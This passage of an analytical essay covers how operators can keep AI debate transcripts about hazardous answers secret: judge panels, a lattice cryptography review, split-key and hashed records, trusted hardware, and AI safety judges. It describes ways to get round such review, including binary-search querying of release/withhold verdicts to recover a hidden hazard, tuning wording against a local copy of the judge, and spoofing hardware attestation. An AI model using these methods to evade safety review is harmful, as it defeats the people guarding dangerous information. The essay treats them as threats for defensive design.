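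The duty to give a summary also lets the person who asked the question respond to the objection. The locksmith who asked the oracle about worn keys takes no part in the debate, but may know something that would change the verdict, for example that the manufacturer recalled the faulty lock years ago. The locksmith can't mention this without some idea of the objection. But a summary with enough detail for the locksmith to answer could also lead a burglar to the lock.

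### Testers who already know the secret

A debate adds less exposure if its judges already know the dangerous material. Anthropic has taken this approach with nuclear weapons. Since 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, has tested Claude models in a top-secret computing environment. US law restricts much of the information about weapon design, so Anthropic's staff could not have written all the right questions or marked the answers.

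In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA described a filter they had built together. NNSA specialists wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an innocent one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list general enough for Anthropic's uncleared engineers to read. To protect its users' privacy, Anthropic tested the filter on several hundred artificial prompts instead of sharing real conversations. It caught 94.8% of the test questions about weapons and raised no false alarms. In actual use it wrongly flagged some conversations, such as ones about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic cleared these with a further check that looked at several conversations together.

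The specialists gave the engineers what they needed to build the filter but withheld the secrets behind it. A panel of cleared judges could do the same by giving an operator a verdict and a few general warning signs. But engineers who can't see the secrets can't tell whether the list of signs is missing anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related problem in *Wired* in October 2025. If a model never learned sensitive nuclear facts, its failure to reveal any doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions. Outsiders can't judge whether they did without knowing more about the tests.

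The arrangement also depends on some people already knowing about the danger. Weapons laboratories have studied bomb design for eighty years, so there are experts to ask. If an oracle has just discovered a danger, every human judge will be learning about it for the first time.

### The lattice cryptography review

Reviewers faced that situation in November 2026, when an internal Claude model found new results on lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 16 November Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government. The cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which lists 21 members from universities and companies in several countries, all serving in a personal capacity. According to CIRG, Anthropic sent the results to "several" of them, so far fewer than 21 members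 may have read them early.

The most important result was a quantum attack on *module lattices*, the structures behind the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Such a lattice has $k$ components of size $n$, and the attack takes roughly

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

steps, where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is a polynomial in $k$. If $k$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, the number of steps rises far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep $n$ at 256 and become more secure by increasing $k$, which makes the exponent larger. The attack is therefore a serious theoretical advance that doesn't threaten the standards as people use them now.

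CIRG mentions in a footnote that the reviewers used AI models to optimise the attack. They had good reason to, because a better version might have been cheap enough to matter. But they published their assessment on the same day as Anthropic's papers, so they almost certainly gave the models unpublished material. The group did not name the models, but depending on who ran them, this could have created further records of the material.

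On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, and the group published its statement. The reviewers found no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on those that use less structured lattices. Three of the papers supported the security of lattice cryptography. The reviewers advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and choose the highest security level they could. They also strongly recommended standardising more alternatives, which suggests that the group was not just defending its members' work. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, had helped design both standards under review, and the best experts often have such a stake.

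Outsiders could check a lot because they had the papers and versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A reader who doubts a proof can run it, and then only has to check that the formal statements match the claims in the papers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models had made that comparison before publication. The group's own cost estimate was harder to check because its statement gave a lower bound without the optimised attack or the calculation.

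### What the rumours did

The early readers apparently kept the method secret for two weeks but revealed that it existed. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA, an older and very widely used encryption method. People on social media still claimed that an AI company had broken RSA.

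The review group's appearance then added to the speculation. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to its website, which listed a forthcoming statement. He had to explain that the group was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the website had no information about how the group chose what to review, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. A standing panel with public rules and regular meetings would attract less attention, because its meetings would not mean that anyone had found something.

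Elon Musk wrote that he had also heard about a break of RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. On 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was examining the claim (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). The rumours had therefore diverted a government agency to a method that the papers did not attack. Some of the talk may not have come from a leak. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of it to a misreading of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries.

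They were, but the discoveries were not the lattice results.

### The weaknesses that nobody published

On 2 December, three US agencies warned about discoveries that AI companies had reported to them, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the NSA, separately wrote that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a significant threat. Both statements can be true, because spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so an attack that is impractical today can still endanger a message sent today.

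Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was at first unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The next day, according to Martin, the British cybersecurity agency, which had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, said the discovery was something else. Anthropic (2026) confirmed this on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

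| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Encryption affected | Standards meant to resist quantum computers | Some older encryption now in use |
| Known reviewers | Members of the review group, and the US government | The US government, which briefed Britain |
| Published | Papers, computer-checked proofs and an outside assessment | General warnings and advice |

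Outsiders can't check how serious these weaknesses are or which systems have them. A British agency confirmed that the discovery is valid, which is useful, but the agency had learned of it from the US government. The review group's statement covers only the lattice results. Outsiders also can't judge the risk of a leak, because the companies did not say how many people know the details.

People tried to work out the answer from the official advice. The NSA had told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, and suggested larger versions of some older ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken the listed methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected some of the reactions. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that the problem was probably in 256-bit *elliptic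 curves*, another common basis for encryption, and that RSA might be fine for a while. He also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since the agencies had mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and couldn't give details, but he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

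Prince and Valsorda give different advice on RSA, and outsiders can't tell whether Prince was hinting at something or just being cautious. If Valsorda is right, the agency's practical advice revealed most of what it had declined to say. Otherwise, some operators may now hurry to replace the wrong systems first. A panel that withholds an oracle's answer and then advises people how to protect themselves would also risk either revealing the answer or misdirecting them.

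Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had recommended roughly this kind of announcement before the warning. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats his argument, made to *Nature*, that a company with a practical attack should reveal that it exists, keep the details secret and give everyone time to switch. This is probably the best option when millions of people have to act on a warning, but it also causes some harm. The joint statement did not say whether elliptic curves, which Bitcoin relies on, were affected, but by 5 December Bitcoin's price had fallen more than 25% in four days, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

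The secret may not last long, however carefully the companies chose the people who know it. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. As of 6 December, neither they nor the US government had named an affected algorithm.

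## Sealing the record and erasing the judge

Even if every judge keeps quiet, the transcript can leak, and in the earlier leak model it was as risky as five extra people. An operator still has reasons to keep it, because the locksmith may appeal the verdict, an auditor may want to check the panel's work, and developers can learn from debates that went wrong. A *sealed transcript* is a record that the operator keeps but that can be opened only by named people or only under set conditions. A stronger seal makes theft harder, but it usually makes appeals, audits and learning harder too.

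### Five ways to seal a transcript

The weakest seal is *restricted access*, where the operator gives only a few people permission to open the file. OpenAI (2025) did this with customers' chats that it had to keep for a lawsuit, allowing only a small, audited legal and security team to reach them. This keeps out outsiders and most employees, and appeals and audits stay easy because someone can open the file at any time. But it doesn't protect against a dishonest team member or anyone who takes over a team member's account.

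With *split-key encryption*, the operator encrypts the transcript and divides the key among several holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to open it. If any two holders should be enough, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. To require three holders, the operator can use a parabola instead of a line.

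If each share leaks at 0.5% a year, the rate used earlier for the transcript, it has a 4.9% chance of leaking within ten years. With five holders, the chance that at least three shares leak in that time is 0.11%, provided the leaks are independent. The earlier comparison of choices left out the transcript. The table below adds it for a review by three judges, with the other values unchanged.

| Transcript | Chance that the argument leaks in ten years | Average value of the review |
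|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | 7.7% | −0.34 |
| Key split among five holders, any three can open it | 3.1% | +0.10 |
| Deleted at once | 3.0% | +0.11 |

On these numbers, keeping an ordinary file makes a worthwhile review harmful, while splitting the key is almost as safe as deletion. But the table overstates the safety of splitting the key, because one break-in could expose several shares if the holders work for the same company or use the same software.

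Opening the record also exposes whoever reads it. Under the earlier assumptions, about 9% of the answers the judges withhold are dangerous, and the rest are false alarms. An appeal to three new judges adds about a 3% chance of a leak, so it is worth holding only if the chance that the answer is dangerous is below about 3%. The operator should therefore ask for new evidence first, such as proof that the manufacturer recalled the faulty lock. The original judges could hear the appeal with almost no extra exposure, but they might repeat their mistake.

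A *published hash* makes tampering with the transcript detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint. If the operator publishes the hash on the day of the debate, an auditor who later opens the transcript can tell whether anyone has changed it. A hash doesn't hide or store the text, so the operator has to combine it with another seal.

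A carelessly made hash can also reveal redacted text. Suppose a burglar has a transcript missing only the machine's setting, and there are 500 possible settings. The burglar can fill in each setting and hash the result until it matches the original hash. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. If the number leaks with the transcript, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the leaked copy is genuine, much as the government's affidavits confirmed Morland's article.

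Hashes can also let an auditor check part of a record. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses a *Merkle tree* to certify results for several parties at once. The same method would work for a debate with four statements, A to D. The operator hashes each statement, combines the hashes of A and B and those of C and D, then combines the two results into one hash and publishes it. To check C against the published hash, an auditor needs only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. An auditor could verify what the defender conceded without reading how the critic stops the key from jamming.

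*Timed unsealing* keeps everyone, including the operator, out of the record until a set date. It stops a later manager from looking early and lets historians audit the record eventually. But nobody can use the record for an early appeal, or learn from a mistake until the system that made it is obsolete. The date is also hard to choose. The Pentagon task force mentioned earlier expected secrets to last five years at most, yet governments still guard bomb designs from the 1950s.

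Enforcing the date is difficult too. Key holders who promise to wait can break their promise. A *time-lock puzzle* replaces the promise with a calculation that should take years because each step depends on the previous one. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. An operator who used such a puzzle would be relying on a forecast of computer speeds to keep dangerous information secret.

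*Deletion* is the strongest seal, if it includes every backup and note. It protects against future thieves, employees and court orders. But the locksmith can no longer appeal on the record, and auditors can't check whether the judge ignored a good argument. If a released answer later causes harm, investigators won't know whether the critic had warned of it. Deletion also protects a careless or corrupt panel by removing evidence of what it did.

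A reasonable compromise is to split the key for a year or two, when appeals are most likely, and then delete the transcript. The operator could keep the verdict, the judges' names and a general reason such as "building security". Outsiders could then count the verdicts and compare panels, but not assess the arguments.

### Transcripts as training data

Deleting the file is not enough if developers have already trained a model on it. Training on a text changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes, making the model more likely to produce that text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. A model might similarly reproduce the correction that stops the master key from jamming, or explain it in new words that a search for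 the original would miss.

Debate was meant mainly as a training method, so this problem arises even if nobody stores transcripts. When a critic wins, training makes it more likely to produce similar statements. The critic had already thought of the correction, so training may not add much to what it could work out. But training can make the critic more likely to offer the correction to a user, and a different model trained on the transcript may learn something new. Each copy of the trained model then contains that material, and the people who run the copies may not know.

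Developers can reduce the risk by training on debates about invented dangers, such as the fictional lock, instead of real ones. They would lose the most relevant examples, since an invented danger may be easier to recognise than one that an oracle has just discovered. If a hazardous transcript accidentally gets into the training data, the safest remedy is to restore a version of the model saved before that training.

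### When a court forbids deletion

An operator may also lose the right to delete. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers joined. The publishers wanted chat logs that could show ChatGPT reproducing their work. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep all its logs. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, but OpenAI was reluctant, citing users' wishes and privacy laws.

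On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep from then on all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and output for paying business customers that OpenAI had kept for only 30 days.

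OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites.

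The dispute over evidence continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. A lawyer for several of them accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*), and the filing alleged that it had acted in bad faith (Ray, 2026, *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*). These are one side's accusations. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arguments over whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on that question, so the 2025 logs may stay in storage for a long time.

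A similar order could cover debate transcripts that an operator had promised its judges it would delete. Deleting transcripts quickly helps, because a court can't obtain ones that are already gone. But American litigants must keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and Wang's order applied to future data. An operator could ask for an exception and offer a summary instead, as prosecutors can with classified evidence. It shouldn't tell its judges or users that deletion is certain.

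### An AI judge that forgets

An operator can erase an AI judge's working memory after a debate and start the next one with a fresh copy, which isn't possible with a human judge. The operator also has to stop anyone from reading the debate while it is running. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a current design in which the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. The 2026 paper also explains *attestation*, a signed report that lets a remote user check which software is running before sending it secret data.

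Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, proposed using such hardware to sell inventions. An inventor has to explain an idea to get paid, but the buyer can then use it without paying. In their scheme, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into the protected environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the buyer's agent, which has a spending limit. If they agree on a price, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either agent leaves without a deal, the environment deletes the whole session.

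A debate about a dangerous answer needs the same conditional release, but the argument should stay sealed whatever the verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general design that suits this, the *trusted capable model environment*. Its model keeps no memory of what it reads, fixed rules control what enters and leaves, and the users can check that the agreed model and rules are in place. They must still trust the model to do the task well. In one example, a regulator's model examines a company's private code and database and can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the company handles personal data unsafely.

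Combining the two proposals gives the following procedure for a debate:

1. The operator and an outside checker agree on the debaters, the judge model, its instructions and two possible outputs, "release" and "withhold".
2. The checker uses attestation to confirm that the environment is running exactly that software.
3. The oracle's answer enters the environment in encrypted form, and the models debate it there.
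4. A simple program lets out the verdict and blocks everything else.
5. The environment erases the answer, the transcript and the judge's working memory.

If the verdict is to release, the answer goes to the user before the environment erases its copy. If the oracle runs on another machine, the operator must also erase the copy there. When everything works, no person has read the critic's argument and no transcript survives, so the leak probability in the earlier model falls to almost zero.

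Erasure is also less of a loss here than with human judges, because the operator can repeat the debate. An auditor could run the same models on a sealed copy of the answer and see whether the verdict changes. For a hidden hazard, keeping the answer is much safer than keeping the argument. But an operator that wants to release an answer could abuse this by secretly repeating the debate until it gets a favourable verdict. If the judge misses a danger 5% of the time and each run is independent, 20 debates give a 64% chance of at least one such verdict. The checker therefore has to register each answer before its debate, for example by recording its hash, and count only the first verdict.

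Cryptography could in principle provide stronger secrecy than protected hardware, but a zero-knowledge proof would require someone to define "dangerous to release" in precise mathematical terms. Shumailov and colleagues turn to trusted models partly because ordinary language rarely allows that precision, and they accept weaker guarantees in return. Running a model on encrypted data avoids trusting the hardware but is extremely slow. One system that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes per *token* (a word or part of a word), even with a small model, so a debate of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days. Protected hardware usually slows a model by less than 7%.

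### Weaknesses of the protected environment

Nvidia's chips can now run large judges in protected mode. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues criticized that mode for not encrypting data in the chip's own memory. By 2026, the Blackwell design protected data there and on the links between chips, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes protected groups of up to eight chips. The machine's operator still starts the protected programs and manages the network between the chips, so it can interrupt a debate even if it can't read it.

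Someone with physical access to the machine may still be able to read the data inside, though. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text, so repeated patterns are visible. The researchers used these patterns to recover a secret key that Intel's hardware uses to prove it is genuine. With that key, an unprotected computer can pass as a protected one. They also ran AI programs without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

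The attack affected recent Intel and AMD server processors, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it came a few weeks after two other attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attackers with physical access, and Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing chips. That may be acceptable for a company that rents protected hardware from a cloud provider it trusts. It is much worse for outsiders who want assurance that an oracle's operator isn't reading the debates, because the operator houses the machine. Someone independent should house it instead, and the checker should accept reports only from particular processors in known places.

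Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among environments from several providers, so that a thief would have to break into more than one. They calculate that this protects secrets only up to a certain value, because above it the providers would profit from colluding despite the penalties. A method of mass murder could easily be worth more than any such limit, and a hostile government might not care about penalties. The judge also has to read the whole argument in one place, so splitting protects a stored record better than a debate in progress.

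The judge's output can leak secrets even when the hardware works perfectly. Duddu and He built a system with three small language models that answered questions about private documents. When users wrote questions designed to extract protected details, the undefended models revealed those details in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the task. Extra training and a second model that checked and rewrote suspicious answers cut the rate to 4% or less. These rates count only the details that the researchers' software had marked as sensitive, so the true rates may be higher.

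A judge that can only output "release" or "withhold" can't repeat the critic's correction, but the time it takes may still leak information. Duddu and He point out that longer answers take longer to generate, so an observer can estimate an answer's length from the delay. Their method makes every answer take the same amount of work. Debates would need similar protection, because a long debate suggests that the critic found a danger the judge missed at first. The environment could hold every verdict until a fixed time, even if the debate ended early.

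### What the verdicts reveal

A verdict with two possible outcomes reveals at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. But someone who can submit variants of an answer can collect many bits, because $n$ verdicts can distinguish up to $2^n$ possibilities.

Suppose a burglar knows that one of about a million settings on a key-cutting machine produces a master key. The burglar gets the oracle to write an answer that covers half the settings, and sees whether the judge withholds it. If the judge withholds it, the right setting is probably in that half. The burglar then halves the remaining settings and tries again. After 20 verdicts, the burglar can single out one of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ settings without seeing an argument.

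This needs a judge that reliably recognises the dangerous half and a burglar who can control what the oracle writes, so 20 is the minimum. Ordinary verdicts reveal much less because they are usually predictable. If a judge withholds a share $p$ of answers, the average information in a verdict is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. A user whose answers the judge withholds about half the time may therefore be searching for something, and the operator should take a closer look.

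Random errors in the verdicts do little to protect the secret. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, an attacker needs about 28 verdicts instead of 20 to single out one of a million settings. Adding enough deliberate errors to stop the search would also make the verdicts unreliable for everyone else. Publishing more detail makes the search easier. A score from one to ten can reveal 3.3 bits, so six scores could be enough to find the setting. The operator should therefore publish only the verdict.

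Query limits help more. If each user gets ten verdicts, the burglar still has about 1,000 settings left to try. But two burglars who share their results can finish the search, as can one burglar with two accounts. A limit on each subject would be safer, so that all questions about worn keys count toward the same limit. Honest locksmiths would then share that limit, and a burglar could use it up before they ask anything.

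The operator could also give closely related questions the same verdict, or delay verdicts so that a long search takes months. All these measures require a list of earlier questions, which a separate system has to keep because the judge is erased after each debate. A thief who obtained the list would learn which subjects people are probing. Storing hashes instead of the questions won't solve this, because changing one word of a question changes its hash completely.

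Limits on attempts provide no protection if an attacker can run their own copy of the judge. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice requires open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. But someone with those weights can test as many variants as they like in search of wording that fools the judge. Keeping the weights private prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust a model they can't examine.

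### How well AI judges recognise danger

Secrecy is worth little if the judge releases too many dangerous answers. With the values used earlier, a review by a judge that leaks nothing is worth holding if the judge catches more than about 91% of dangerous answers, compared with about 94% for a panel of three human judges. Perfect secrecy therefore makes up for about three percentage points of accuracy, and an AI judge that is less accurate than the panel by more than that should not replace it.

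*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a system with the same three roles as the key-cutting debate. The system first screens out obvious refusals and picks five safety issues that suit the case, such as possible physical harm. It also removes meaningless text that might confuse the models. A critic then argues that the response is unsafe, a defender answers, and a judge model gives a risk score from one to ten, which the system converts into a safe or unsafe verdict.

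The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels for 11,100 responses that other AI models gave to 100 harmful requests in various disguises. They measured agreement by *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B, a model trained to detect unsafe text | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B without debate | 0.57 |
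| Qwen3-14B, one round of debate | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, judging alone | 0.76 |

Debate helped a small model come close to a much larger one at 46% of the cost. Most of the gain came in the first round, which is encouraging for keeping transcripts short. If half the responses were unsafe, a kappa of 0.73 would mean agreeing with people about 87% of the time. This measures agreement rather than the share of dangerous answers caught, but it gives no reason to think the system could reach 91%.

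These are old models, and a strong model from late 2026 would probably do much better. The test is a bigger problem. Each conversation began with a harmful request, so the danger was mostly plain, and human labels were treated as the correct answers. The labelers might have marked an answer safe if its hazard was hidden, as in the worn-key procedure. Lin and colleagues also warn that fixing five issues in advance could make the system miss a new kind of harm. They recommend such judges for sorting cases and comparing models, but not as a replacement for human oversight when the stakes are high.

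Newer results are better, but on narrower questions. The checking model in Duddu and He's 2026 system helped stop nearly all the leaks they tested, but it had a list of the details to protect. The nuclear filter that Anthropic built with American weapons specialists also worked from a list of warning signs. An AI judge in a debate has no such list, although the critic supplies something similar by pointing out the danger. In Google's mathematics experiment, a critic helped a weaker judge, but it is much easier to establish whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct than whether an oracle's answer will lead to harm.

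### Human judgement and trust in the judge

A person on a panel can notice that an argument is strange, ask an unexpected question or refuse to decide. People also have to choose how much danger to accept in return for a useful answer, and an AI judge applies whatever choice its developers made, perhaps without realising they had made one. Identical copies of an AI judge share the same weaknesses. If a critic finds a phrase that sways one copy, it can use it in every debate, but it would have to persuade each new human panel afresh.

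An operator could let the AI judge settle clear cases and send doubtful ones to people cleared to see hazardous material. As with a single human judge, these people would also hear a random sample of debates. A 2% sample would expose them to 20 debates in every thousand, most of them about harmless answers.

Attestation shows that a particular model with particular instructions produced the verdict, even after the environment has erased the debate. It can't replace these checks, because a biased judge also passes attestation. Someone has to test the judge on known dangers and repeat the tests after each update. The testers have to read hazardous material, so some of the exposure moves from the judges to them. Lin and colleagues recommend warning people who label harmful responses and letting them opt out.

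The operator shouldn't do this testing alone, for the same reason that it shouldn't appoint human judges. It may also have trained the oracle, the debaters and the AI judge, and models with similar training can overlook the same danger. Duddu and He chose a checking model from a different company than the models it supervised, and an operator could do the same for its judge. An independent body could choose the test cases and keep them secret, so that developers can't train the judge to pass them. Its members would need the same vetting as human judges, but they could test a judge on a few hundred known dangers without hearing every new one.
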